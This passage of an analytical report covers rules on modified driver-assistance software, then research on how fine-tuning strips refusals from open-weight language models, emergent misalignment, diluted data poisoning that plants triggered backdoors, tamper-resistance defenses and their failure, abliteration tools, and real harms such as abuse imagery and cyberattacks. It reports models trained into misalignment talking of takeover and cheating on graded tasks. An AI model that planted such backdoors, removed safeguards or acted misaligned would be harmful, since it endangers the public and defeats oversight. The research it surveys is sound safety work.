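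Mandatory updates also have a drawback. In June 2026, California's transportation committee analyzed a bill that would have barred manufacturers from using updates to remove drivers' manual control. Its author feared that an update installed without notice could leave Californians unable to drive their cars themselves. The committee warned that some updates fix security or safety problems, and that letting owners refuse them could endanger everyone on the road. It proposed instead to protect the driver's ability to switch the assistance off. That is a sensible compromise, because switching off Level 2 puts the driver back in control and avoids the danger of disabling only the monitoring, which would let the car drive unsupervised.

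### Approval before sale in Europe

American carmakers certify their own cars, and NHTSA looks for problems afterward. In the European Union, an approval authority must approve a type of vehicle before the manufacturer can sell it. The authority tests it against EU rules and technical regulations agreed at the United Nations.

Two UN regulations are directly relevant to modified driver assistance. Regulation 171, in force since September 2024, requires Level 2 systems to monitor whether the driver is engaged, escalate their warnings, and respond safely if the driver stays unresponsive. Regulation 156 covers software updates. Manufacturers must have a process for checking whether an update affects anything the authority approved, and must seek a new or extended approval if it does. They must also protect the record of a car's software version from unauthorized changes.

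The rules are written for a manufacturer that stays responsible for the software throughout the car's life. An openpilot fork that volunteers write for hundreds of car models and change every week has no realistic way through this process.

National laws extend the approval requirements to the owner. In Germany, a car's operating permit lapses if someone changes the car in a way likely to endanger other road users, and driving it on public roads is then an offense. The owner may also have trouble with the insurer. The German rule reaches much further than section 30122, but enforcing it depends on someone noticing the change. Periodic inspections are better at catching permanent changes than removable ones such as a comma four, which an owner can take off the windshield in minutes.

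### Criminal liability in China

Chinese regulators tightened their supervision of driver assistance in 2025. They told carmakers to stop exaggerating what their systems could do and to accept closer control of software updates. In September they published a draft mandatory standard for Level 2 systems that would require cars to monitor both the driver's hands and eyes. Meanwhile, Chinese shops were selling steering-wheel weights as "smart-driving wonder gadgets", a rough translation of the Chinese name.

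The clearest judgment came from a court in Hangzhou, which convicted a man of dangerous driving after he used an attachment to fool his car's driver monitoring. He had been drinking, switched on the driver assistance, moved to the passenger seat and fell asleep while the car drove on. The court reasoned that a driver who turns on Level 2 assistance is still the driver, even from another seat. In February 2026 the Supreme People's Court published the case as a guiding case, which lower courts are expected to consult.

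This approach let the court avoid the hardest questions about devices, such as whether a weight was vehicle equipment and what its seller had intended. The court would presumably have reached the same result if the driver had installed a fork without monitoring. But the offense was drunk driving, so the case offers little guidance on a sober owner who uses the same attachment and pays attention. The approach also works only after the dangerous trip has begun.

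### Which link each rule reaches

A modified system involves a hardware maker, a seller, a software author, a host that stores the software for download, and an owner who installs it. The table shows which of them each rule can cover. The entries for software authors and hosts are the least certain, because courts have rarely had to apply these rules to free code.

| Rule | Maker | Seller | Software author | Host | Owner |
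|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US defect and recall law | Yes | Partly | Probably | Unlikely | No |
| Section 30122 | If it disables a required feature | If it disables a required feature | Unlikely | No | No |
| California's defeat-device ban | Yes | Yes | Unclear | Unclear | Yes |
| Clean Air Act | Yes | Yes | Probably | Unclear | Yes |
| US copyright law on software locks | If it makes bypass tools | If it sells bypass tools | If the code bypasses locks | Possibly | Exempt for lawful changes |
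| European approval and German permit rules | Yes | Partly | Only if seeking approval | No | Yes |
| Chinese dangerous-driving law | No | No | No | No | Yes, as driver |

Regulators have had the most success with manufacturers, which are easy to find, sell products that can be regulated, and have something to lose. Regulators stopped the comma one with a single letter and changed two million Teslas with a single recall. Rules for owners cover more of the conduct that matters, but enforcing them requires inspecting millions of cars.

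The sites that host forks are the least regulated part of the supply chain, although many owners download from the same few sites. A copyright claim is the usual way to get code removed from a website, but openpilot's license permits copying and alteration, so comma.ai would have no claim against most forks. A safety regulator that found a fork defective could ask the host to take it down. The host might well agree, but anyone with a copy could upload it elsewhere the same day.

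## Experiments on fine-tuning: which model safeguards survive

Nobody can recall downloaded copies of a model, so its safeguards have to survive whatever their owners do to them. Openpilot checks steering and braking commands on a separate computer, but a model's refusals depend on the weights that fine-tuning changes.

### Why new training disturbs old behavior

A fine-tuning example is usually a prompt paired with the answer the trainer wants. The model works through the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives a probability to each possible next token. Training then adjusts the weights to reduce a number called the loss:

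L(θ) = −Σ log p_θ(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Here θ is the set of weights, x is the prompt, and yₜ is the token at position t of the example answer. The sum covers every token of every example. A token adds about 0.1 to the loss if the model assigned it a probability of 0.9, and 4.6 if the model assigned it 0.01, so training tends to change the model most on tokens it considered unlikely.

The fine-tuning loss measures only how well the model predicts the new examples. Suppose a company fine-tunes a model on its support tickets. Two sets of weights could predict those tickets equally well, and so have the same loss, even if one still refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent and the other doesn't. Some refusals usually survive because training starts from weights that refuse and may not move them far. A trainer who knows about this risk can make refusals more likely to survive by mixing in examples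 of them or adding a penalty for departing from the original model.

### Refusals that are a few words deep

Refusal training is especially easy to disturb. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) tested small versions of Meta's Llama 2 and Google's Gemma on 330 harmful requests. Llama 2 began 96% of its answers with "I cannot" or "I apologize". Versions of the two models without refusal training gave harmful answers to 69% and 85% of the requests, but when the researchers made every answer start with "I apologize, but I cannot", those shares fell to 2% and 1%. The models had presumably learned from ordinary text that people who begin by refusing seldom go on to help.

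Refusal training mostly affects those opening words. When the researchers compared models with and without it, token by token along harmful answers, the predictions differed sharply for the first few tokens and much less afterward. The probability of a harmful answer is the probability of its opening multiplied by the probability of the rest given that opening, so refusal training can bring the answer's probability close to zero by reducing only the first factor. If the model begins a harmful answer for any reason, it continues much as it would have without the training.

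The usual training methods encourage this shortcut. People who write example refusals put the refusal at the start, so the examples never show a model stopping partway through a harmful answer. When developers instead reward a model for its own safe answers, it soon starts nearly all of them with a refusal and gets almost no training in stopping midway.

Fine-tuning can therefore undo the safeguard by changing only a few words. By 2023 researchers knew that deliberately removing refusal training was cheap, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* still says safeguards are much easier to remove from open-weight models than from closed ones.

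Developers can make refusals deeper, so that a model is more likely to refuse even after an answer has started harmfully. Qi and colleagues trained Llama 2 on artificial examples in which an answer starts this way and then turns into a refusal. When they supplied the beginning of a harmful answer, the original model gave a harmful response 42% to 57% of the time, and the retrained one 3% to 5%. A newer method in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) suppressed harmful text between the 20th and 100th tokens of an answer 2.7 times as strongly as standard training did. The retrained Llama 2's refusals also held up better under harmless fine-tuning, but training on harmful examples could still undo them.

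### Safety loss after harmless fine-tuning

The same researchers fine-tuned both models on three ordinary tasks and then repeated the 330 harmful requests. They also fine-tuned them with a modified loss that penalizes large changes to the first five tokens of an answer. The table gives the share of requests that got a harmful answer.

| Fine-tuning task | Llama 2, ordinary loss | Llama 2, protected opening | Gemma, ordinary loss | Gemma, protected opening |
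|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5% | – | 1.8% | – |
| Summarizing chats | 23.4% | 3.2% | 2.0% | 2.4% |
| Writing database queries | 15.4% | 3.2% | 2.8% | 2.4% |
| Solving math problems | 3.3% | 2.0% | 2.9% | 1.7% |

After fine-tuning on chat summaries, Llama 2 answered about 77 of the 330 requests harmfully, up from about 5. The same summaries hardly changed Gemma, a model of similar size, so an owner can't predict from the task alone how much fine-tuning will weaken a model's safeguards.

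Protecting the opening prevented most of the loss of refusals. Llama 2 did almost as well on summaries and database queries as it did with the ordinary loss function, though it scored 37% instead of 42% on math problems. The method would suit a company that offers fine-tuning as a hosted service, because the company controls the loss function. It would also help a careful owner of an open-weight model, but an owner who wants to remove the refusals can use the ordinary loss function.

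The average effect of harmless fine-tuning may be smaller than Llama 2's results suggest. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) cites a study in which such fine-tuning raised harmful response rates by 6.51% in models that use all their weights for every token. An average would still hide cases like the chat summaries, and an owner can find out whether their own model is affected only by testing its refusals again after training.

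### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning can also change how a model responds to harmless requests. In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o, which OpenAI lets customers fine-tune, to write code with security holes. The resulting model talked about killing people and taking over the world when asked questions unrelated to code. They called this spread of bad behavior from one narrow task to many others "emergent misalignment."

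A model with emergent misalignment can still refuse direct harmful requests, as *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) points out, so the refusal test that would have caught Llama 2's loss of refusals might miss it. The bad behavior also varies with the training data. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), models trained on insecure code tend to seek control and violate privacy, while those trained on incorrect advice recommend harmful things.

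The original experiment probably made misaligned answers look more common than they are. Betley and colleagues found them about 20% of the time on eight questions they picked afterward because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions chosen in advance, the rate was 6%.

Schreiber and Goldstein ran the largest replication, with 240 prompts and more than a million responses. They trained one copy of each model on insecure code and another on secure code for comparison, since any fine-tuning can slightly weaken a model's safety. One prompt asked the model to finish a sentence about what it would do after a betrayal. The copy of DeepSeek-V3.1 trained on secure code wrote that it would "end the friendship", while the copy trained on insecure code described threatening the person with a gun.

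GPT-4o became misaligned again, but only 2 of 12 open-weight models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, did so in both training runs. Each has more than 200 billion parameters. Three others became misaligned in only one run, although the runs differed only in their random starting conditions. An owner who tests one fine-tuned model and finds nothing wrong therefore can't assume that another run with the same data will give the same result.

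Smaller models can also become misaligned, depending on the fine-tuning data. Schreiber and Goldstein cite work in which Qwen3-32B showed no emergent misalignment after training on insecure code but gave misaligned answers about 42% of the time after training on bad medical advice. Other researchers have produced emergent misalignment with financial and extreme-sports advice, according to *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026).

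Few owners want a model that writes insecure code or gives bad medical advice. But a company could easily train on its own old code without knowing how many security holes that code contains, or on forum posts in which people without medical training confidently discuss their symptoms.

The cause is still in dispute. One possibility is that the model learned something like a bad character from its original training text, and that narrow training brings it out. Two findings fit this idea, though neither rules out other explanations. Researchers have found similar internal patterns in models that they fine-tuned separately. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, used a model's internal activity before narrow training to partly predict which questions it would answer badly afterward.

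Stopping training early may help preserve a model's safeguards. In Schreiber and Goldstein's experiments, the models had learned on average 93% of the task before misalignment appeared. DeepSeek-V3.1 was still safe at step 8 of 40, when it had learned nearly all of the task. An owner would have to do little more than test several saved versions. However, early stopping sometimes only hid the problem. An early saved version of Qwen3-235B behaved as badly as the fully trained one when given adversarial prompts.

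Repairing a misaligned model may be harder than it first appeared. Earlier studies reported that a little training on good examples quickly restored good behavior. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) reproduced emergent misalignment but found that most of the rapid repair disappeared once they controlled for response length. They also found that the misalignment was very sensitive to superficial features of the data. I think the evidence supports treating emergent misalignment as a real but erratic risk, which an owner should test for and can't rule out from the model's size or the subject of the data.

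*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes research on three methods that developers use to fix misalignment. All three reduced bad behavior, but some remained and appeared only when a prompt contained certain cues, which could be innocent.

### Poisoned data that works once diluted

A backdoor is a behavior that appears only in response to a particular cue, called its trigger. An attacker can plant one by slipping poisoned examples into data that other people will use for fine-tuning. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found that clean data, which one would expect to dilute the poison, can strengthen its effect.

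In their simplest experiment, which used a harmless behavior, the researchers told a model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user named Michael. The lists contained no German. A second copy of the model, trained only on these lists, never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 similar lists that the model had written for other users without the German instruction. A copy trained on the mixture answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise.

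The extra training time doesn't explain this, because training for just as long on the poisoned lists alone produced no German. Twenty times as many poisoned lists, with no clean ones, produced at most 4% German.

Clarke and colleagues offer a statistical explanation. Suppose a model learns to predict the behavior as a × task + b × trigger, where task is 1 if the prompt asks for numbers and trigger is 1 if it mentions Michael. Every poisoned example has both, so any a and b that sum to 1 fit the data. Training might settle on a = 0.9 and b = 0.1. If Michael later asks for a story, the prediction is only 0.1, and the model answers in English. The clean examples have the task without the trigger or the behavior, so a must be 0 and b must be 1, and mentioning Michael is then enough to produce the behavior.

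The effect also occurred with misalignment. The poisoned examples showed a model cheating on small tasks, under an instruction that openly asked it only to pass the grading. Developers use instructions like this so that a model will associate the cheating with the instruction and behave well without it. After training on 970 such examples, the model gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions about 7% of the time under that instruction, about as often as before the training. When only 194 of the 970 examples were poisoned and the rest were clean, the rate rose to 16%. Under a normal instruction, the rate did not change.

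If an owner checks a downloaded dataset by fine-tuning a test model on it, the test model may behave perfectly, and the backdoor may form only when the owner mixes in clean examples of the same kind. Testing the final model is better, but the tests would miss the backdoor unless they happened to include the trigger. The experiments used small models. The effect needed a minimum number of poisoned examples and was strongest when the clean data closely resembled them. No one has shown that an attacker has used this method.

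### Training a model to resist tampering

The most direct defense is to train a model so that later training can't easily change it. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) developed a method for this called TAR. They first suppressed a model's knowledge of a dangerous subject by scrambling the internal activity that the subject produces. Then they simulated attacks in repeated rounds. In each round, they fine-tuned copies of the model for 64 steps to bring the knowledge back, measured how well this worked, and adjusted the original weights to make the same attack less effective. After 750 rounds, the knowledge should be hard to recover.

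The loss for this training has two parts:

λ₁ × E[L_tamper(attack(θ))] + λ₂ × L_retain(θ)

The first part is the average result after an attack on the weights θ, and is low when the attack fails. The second is low when the model keeps its ordinary abilities. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between them. This loss depends on how the model behaves after somebody trains it again, unlike the ordinary fine-tuning loss.

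Tamirisa and colleagues tested the method on an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. They measured knowledge of biological weapons indirectly, using multiple-choice biology questions that are not dangerous. A model that guesses gets 25% right. The table compares TAR with RMU, an earlier method of suppressing knowledge, and averages the results of 26 attacks.

| Defense | Biology questions right before attack | After attack | General knowledge questions right |
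|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.5% | 70.5% | 67.3% |
| RMU | 31.2% | 64.9% | 65.8% |
| TAR | 28.1% | 35.2% | 54.7% |

Before any attack, RMU looked almost as good as TAR, but TAR held up better under attack. However, TAR lowered general knowledge scores by nearly 13 percentage points, a large loss for a developer whose model has to compete with others. It was also much less effective at preserving refusals than at restricting hazardous knowledge. After fine-tuning attacks, 64% of attempts to get harmful answers from the TAR model still succeeded, compared with 73% for a model with ordinary refusal training.

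Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) retested the defense in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, repeating three of the original attacks on the published model with the original code. They ran each attack five times with different random seeds, which set the chance elements of training. For all three attacks, the best of the five runs raised the score on the biology questions above 60%. The original paper had reported that two of these attacks failed completely.

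The average result of many attacks is the wrong measure for a security claim, because an attacker can try again and keep the best result. An attack that works one time in three has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts. Most of the 26 attacks were also versions of the same method with different settings, so they covered fewer than 26 distinct methods.

Qi and colleagues found signs that the model had never lost the suppressed knowledge, which came back after training on harmless biology text that contained none of it. With an early version of TAR, putting the questions in the model's usual chat format raised its score from the level of guessing to more than 45% without any training. The defense seems to have worked partly by making new training unstable in its first few steps, which hinders an attacker but has little to do with what the model knows.

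They don't dismiss the approach, but compare it to certifying a safe, where a rating might mean that the safe can withstand an expert with common tools for 15 minutes. Such a rating is useful to a buyer even though every safe can be opened eventually. TAR may still make some attacks harder, and a defense that only prevented accidental weakening would be valuable to honest owners.

Newer defenses have not solved the problem. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) tested TAR and several alternatives and found them still brittle. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (November 2026) concluded that methods meant to make a model forget dangerous knowledge have hidden it without removing it, and that training on a handful of unrelated examples has broken some of the best methods. It describes mathematical guarantees as promising, but nobody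 has demonstrated them on a model as large as today's leading ones.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

If knowledge is hard to remove from a model, a developer can try not to teach it. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text. For some models, they first filtered out documents related to biological threats. The stricter filter discarded any document containing at least two terms from a list, about 8% of the main training text. A milder version used a small classifier to check the flagged documents from the last phase of training and restored those classified as harmless.

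Models can do well on multiple-choice questions without knowing the subject. Always choosing the longest answer, for example, got 46% of the original biology questions right. The researchers therefore dropped questions that other models could guess from the options alone, and added a harder version in which the model never saw the options side by side. On the harder version, the filtered models did no better than chance. Filtering did not lower their scores on general knowledge or common sense.

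The researchers then tried to train the missing knowledge into the filtered models. The filtering remained effective for up to 10,000 steps of training on 305 million tokens of text about biological threats. Earlier defenses, which developers add after the main training, had typically failed within a few hundred steps. Fine-tuning on unrelated text didn't restore the knowledge either. The same fine-tuning quickly defeated circuit breaking, a defense that scrambles a model's internal activity on harmful topics.

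This is strong evidence that filtering lasts longer, but 305 million tokens is only about one 1,800th of the text the model was originally trained on. The attack took 17 hours on two high-end processors, and O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands. They think the main obstacle would be finding good training material. The biology data they used was a fairly harmless substitute for dangerous material, yet it came from a collection of datasets and tests that cost more than $200,000 to make. Truly dangerous material might take rarer expertise to assemble, and it is unknown how much of it an attacker would need.

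Filtering also can't stop a model from using information that someone gives it. When the researchers put a passage containing the answer in the prompt, the filtered models answered well. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defenses withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the passage. This weakness matters more as models learn to search the web. But if a search engine can find the passage, a person could find it without the model, so the marginal risk may be small. The risk would be larger if the model could combine scattered facts that its user would not have understood.

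Partly filtering a model's training data may do very little to limit what it learns about biology. OpenAI filtered hazardous biology from the training data of its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b and roughly halved the amount of text from several other biology datasets. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) compared it with o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology text had not been reduced in this way. After the researchers removed the refusals from both models, the two did about equally well on biology.

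### Behavior and knowledge

O'Brien and colleagues cite Jain and colleagues, who found that fine-tuning usually adds a thin "wrapper" around a model's abilities and leaves the abilities in place. Refusal training adds such a wrapper, while good filtering of the training data keeps the model from learning much of the unwanted capability in the first place. On present evidence, filtering therefore lasts much longer than refusal training, though neither is permanent.

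The advantage seems to apply only to knowledge. When other researchers filtered toxic and generally harmful text from training data, the models were sometimes easier to trick than unfiltered ones and did not consistently resist fine-tuning better. O'Brien and colleagues suggest a reason. Precise facts about a pathogen come from few documents, so a filter can catch most of them. A model needs no special facts to be rude or willing to help with a crime, and it can pick up these tendencies from almost any text. It may even need to have seen bad behavior to recognize and avoid it.

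Filtering is therefore a good candidate for protecting against biological weapons but a poor one for preventing harassment or emergent misalignment. Computer hacking is probably somewhere in between, because much of what an attacker needs to know also makes a model a good programmer. A developer also has to choose what to filter before the most expensive stage of training, and can't change that choice in released copies if a new danger becomes apparent later.

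### Testing the worst case before release

An owner may eventually remove any of these safeguards, so a developer can remove them first and measure what is left. OpenAI did this before it released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with strong technical skills and millions of dollars for computing, who could train an existing model further but couldn't build one of the same quality. They made a version that almost never refused, then trained others to be as capable as possible in biology and in hacking. OpenAI released none of these versions.

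Testing only the released model can mislead, because refusals can hide the model's knowledge. On a set of written questions about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the modified version scored higher than human experts.

The modified model did less well on other biology tests. It remained worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures, even after training aimed at that skill. It beat o3, then one of OpenAI's best closed models, by a single point on one of the company's own biology tests and scored lower than o3 on the others. Training hardly improved its hacking. The gain on professional-level exercises was within the margin of error, and the model could not complete any of the simulated attacks on a computer network without hints.

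OpenAI rates a model's capability in biology as "High" if it can meaningfully help a novice create a known biological threat. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that OpenAI's safety advisers reviewed the tests and concluded that the model did not reach this level in biology, chemistry or hacking, even after the extra training. The company also judged the marginal risk to be small, because another open-weight model already scored about as well on most of the biology tests.

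If anything, the comparison was unfair to gpt-oss, because Wallace and colleagues didn't give its rivals the same extra training. The result for gpt-oss on its own is less certain. The researchers admit that they had limited training data and fairly simple tools, and that an attacker might gain more by training the model on the documents that OpenAI had filtered out. Attackers can also wait for better tools and data to become available, then use them on the copies of gpt-oss that people downloaded in 2025.

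Wallace and colleagues themselves point out a further weakness of relying on marginal risk. If each new open-weight model is only three points better on a test than the last, every developer can truthfully call its contribution small, but after ten releases the best available model will be 30 points better. A developer therefore needs a fixed limit as well as a comparison with what already exists.

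OpenAI had a stake in the outcome, but it published an outline of its methods, and the nonprofit SecureBio helped it run additional biology tests. In August 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported adversarial fine-tuning before release. Developers more often report how reliably their models refuse harmful requests, but refusal is the safeguard that owners can most easily remove.

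## Modified models in circulation: counts, harms and rules

Outside the laboratory, people routinely remove refusals from open-weight models and share the results, mostly on Hugging Face.

### Counting the modified models

In *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, Sokhansanj (2025) searched Hugging Face for language models whose names, tags or descriptions contained words such as "uncensored", "unfiltered" or "jailbreak". By September 9, 2025, the search had found 8,608 repositories, the folders in which the site stores models, from 1,303 accounts. A keyword search misses models that were altered without being advertised as such. It may also include models that still refuse dangerous requests, such as a storytelling model matched by the search term "roleplay".

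Sokhansanj therefore tested 20 of the modified models on 50 unsafe requests. On average, they complied at least partly with 80.0% of the requests, compared with 19.2% for five unmodified models. Model size made little difference, and some 14-billion-parameter models complied as often as models five times as large.

*Uncensored Open-weight Models* (10a Labs, 2026) separates original modified models from repackaged copies. The company collected 17,727 candidate models published between January 2024 and early March 2026 and used OpenAI's GPT-5 to sort them. It found 3,471 originals and 8,164 repackaged copies, most of them compressed to run on home computers. Nobody checked GPT-5's sorting by hand, so its error rate is unknown.

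Two other counts used different definitions. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) counted any model without proper safeguards, which would include models that never had any. Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) covers only "abliterated" models. Abliteration means finding the internal pattern that produces refusals and editing the weights to suppress it, with no further training.

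| Source | Date of count | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokhansanj | September 2025 | Keyword search | 8,608 repositories |
| Lin, Li and colleagues | 2025 | Machine learning from a few known examples | About 11,000 models |
| 10a Labs | March 2026 | Search, then sorting by GPT-5 | 3,471 originals and 8,164 copies |
| Michigan Public | May 2026 | Listed as abliterated | Over 6,000 models |

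Each row counts something different, so the rows can't be compared to measure growth. But Michigan Public also reports that there were about 600 abliterated models in 2024, so the number grew tenfold in roughly two years.

Part of the reason is Heretic, a free tool that appeared in late 2025 and reduced abliteration to a single command. According to 10a Labs, people published about 89 original uncensored models a month before Heretic and about 338 a month afterward. Heretic accounted for a little over half of the later models. Other or unidentified methods produced the remaining 155 or so a month, which is still well above the old rate, so the tool probably doesn't explain the whole increase.

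*Learning From the Best* (2026) counted 2,669,509 public model repositories on Hugging Face as of February 28, 2026. The originals and copies that 10a Labs found, plus 547 blends of uncensored models with others, make up less than 0.5% of them.

### Why a download is not a harm

Hugging Face had recorded 43.1 million downloads of the models in Sokhansanj's count, compared with 38.4 million for a single ordinary model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

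Neither figure shows how many people use the models. Someone who rents a new cloud computer for each session downloads the model every time, and *The ATOM Report* (2026) warns that bots and automated software tests inflate the totals, particularly for small models. A test that fetches a model once a day would add 365 downloads a year even if nobody read its output. Downloads can also understate use, because one person can download a model and offer it to thousands of others through a chat service. 10a Labs found 110 programs that mention a connection to the messaging app Telegram.

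Programs built on the models give a better idea of what the models are for. 10a Labs found 1,643 such programs on the code-sharing site GitHub. General chatbots made up 37%, and cybersecurity tools and document processing 16% each. The company classed 411 programs, or 25%, as explicitly malicious, meaning they were designed for purposes like hacking, fraud or writing malware. The others could serve good or bad purposes. For example, both a security tester working for a client and a thief may need a model that will write an attack on a computer system.

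Even a malicious program may never have harmed anyone, so to connect modified models with actual harm, investigators have to start with a harm that occurred and trace it back to the model.

### Abusive imagery

The strongest evidence of harm concerns sexual imagery of children. In 2023 the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds such material and has it taken down, examined one dark-web forum where users had posted 20,254 AI-generated images in a month. Its analysts assessed 11,108 of them and judged 2,978 to be criminal. The IWF found 13 AI-generated abuse videos in 2024 and 3,440 in 2025. Better video models probably explain much of that increase, though the figures include only the videos the IWF found.

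Text from a model usually harms people only after someone acts on it. But an abusive image of a child is itself illegal in many countries, and it can harm the child it depicts as soon as someone shares it.

Modification often enables this abuse. The IWF has reported that offenders fine-tune freely available models on abuse material, sometimes using only a few videos, and that they make versions to depict particular victims. By running a private copy offline, they also avoid a closed service's filters and the risk that the company will report them. However, the IWF's totals don't show how many images came from fine-tuned models and how many came from unaltered models running without a filter.

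Making sexual images of adults without their consent takes even less technical work. AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* (2026) examined Spaces, web pages on Hugging Face where visitors can use a model without downloading it. AI Forensics also set up its own Spaces and monitored the requests. Of these, 73% were sexual, and 83% of the sexual requests (about 61% of all requests) were to undress or otherwise sexualize a person. Women were the targets in 95% of cases, and 6.7% targeted a minor.

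These are requests, not finished images, and people who visit an image-editing page may differ from Hugging Face's other users. But only 3% of the Spaces that AI Forensics audited showed any evidence of safeguards. To run such a page without safeguards, its creator only has to leave out the filter.

### Fraud and hacking

Criminals were selling access to language models within months of ChatGPT's release. In *Malla* (2024), Lin, Cui and colleagues identified the models behind several of these services. Some ran on uncensored open models, including a version of Llama 2. Others used OpenAI's Davinci models, which were closed but which the researchers also classed as uncensored. The Davinci models were better at writing malicious code and phishing messages than the modified open models.

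That evidence is old, and open models have improved a great deal since. Recent evidence on fraud is mostly about the supply of tools. 10a Labs describes one GitHub user who offers two hacking tools, one of them a malware generator, that run on an uncensored model from the popular Dolphin family. The tools' author did not alter the model further and supplied the criminal purpose through prompts and the surrounding software. No public figures appear to link fraud losses to a modified model.

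In cybersecurity there are identifiable victims. By mid-October 2026, a series of attacks in South Korea had affected 16 financial firms and exposed about 100,000 personal records (Park, 2026, *AI-driven cyberattacks hit 16 financial firms, expose 100,000 records*). According to the security company CrowdStrike, the attacker used ARTEX, a Chinese tool that tests networks for weaknesses, with two open-weight models, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and GLM-5.3, and with xAI's Grok 4.6 (Lee Hyo-jin, 2026, *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks*).

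CrowdStrike's published account doesn't mention altered weights, and the attacker may not have needed to alter any. The nonprofit SaferAI tested GLM-5.2, the model before GLM-5.3, on offensive hacking tasks and on biology tasks with possible military uses. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, the model refused none of them. If GLM-5.3 is similar, its users had no refusals to remove. The harm would then come from releasing a capable model without effective safeguards, and a rule against removing safeguards would not have prevented it.

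Software makers often publish the code for a security fix before users receive the update. Jaeho Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, shows that GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks for six releases of the Firefox browser, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each. A victim would only have had to open a web page. The research group Epoch AI ran this as a controlled test, so nobody lost any data.

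People disagree about how much damage such abilities lead to. In October the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argued that little had visibly changed in the month after GLM-5.3's release. Critics replied that it was too early to tell, and a wave of serious vulnerabilities then became public. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), Lambert largely stands by the argument but admits to being nervous about it. Lambert notes that finding a flaw is only one step, and that in the Firefox case an attacker would still have to get people to visit the page. But persuading people to click on links has seldom been the hard part of a cyberattack.

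### How capable are the models that people can modify?

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures how many days each open-weight model trails the first public closed model to reach the same score on a combined index of tests. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leading open model, matched a closed model released 64 days before its own weights came out on November 4, 2026. By December 3 the lag was 93 days, because 29 days had passed without a better open model. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Both figures leave out any stronger models that companies have kept private.

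The gap seems wider in cybersecurity. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts GLM-5.3 at the level the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute tested the slightly older GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro and measured a gap of four to seven months. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025.

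In November, the Republican chairs of two House committees disputed the idea that Chinese models remain safely six months behind. Their report, from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the select committee on China, says that an American developer found Zhipu's newest model about as good at building attacks as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had judged too dangerous for general release five months earlier. By any of these measures, defenders have less than a year between the first closed model with a given ability and an open one that its owner can alter.

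Most of the modified models in circulation are much weaker than this. The most common size in Sokhansanj's count was about 8 billion parameters, small enough to run on a good home computer, and 41% of the models 10a Labs found had between 3 and 8 billion. The latest large models need expensive hardware to run. But the House Homeland Security Committee says stripping the safeguards from Zhipu's model takes only a few thousand dollars' worth of computing, which a criminal group that can afford to run the model could also afford.

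The report is mainly about ordinary businesses. Airbnb runs customized versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States to help with about 80,000 exchanges a day between guests and hosts, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). DoorDash has approved and deployed 25 families of Chinese models. Neither company paid the developers anything, so sales figures are a poor measure of how widely people use open models. The chairs wrote the report to argue for American alternatives, but these details came from the companies. A careless restriction on modified models would disrupt services like Airbnb's assistant, which is itself a modified model.

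### When a modifier becomes a provider in the EU

The European Union's AI Act places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model, usually the company that developed it and put it on the European market. A provider must document how it trained and tested the model, inform companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training data. Models released under a free and open license are exempt from much of the documentation unless they are powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk. These duties began in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them with fines a year later.

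Under guidelines the Commission issued in July 2025, someone who modifies a model becomes the provider of the new version if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. The new provider has to supply documentation only for the modification. If the original figure is unknown and the modifier can't estimate it, the threshold is a third of 10²³ operations, or a third of 10²⁵ for a model with systemic risk.

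The usual estimate of training compute is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens the model trains on. Take a model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens. The original training used about 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 7.2 × 10²³ operations, and a third of that is 2.4 × 10²³.

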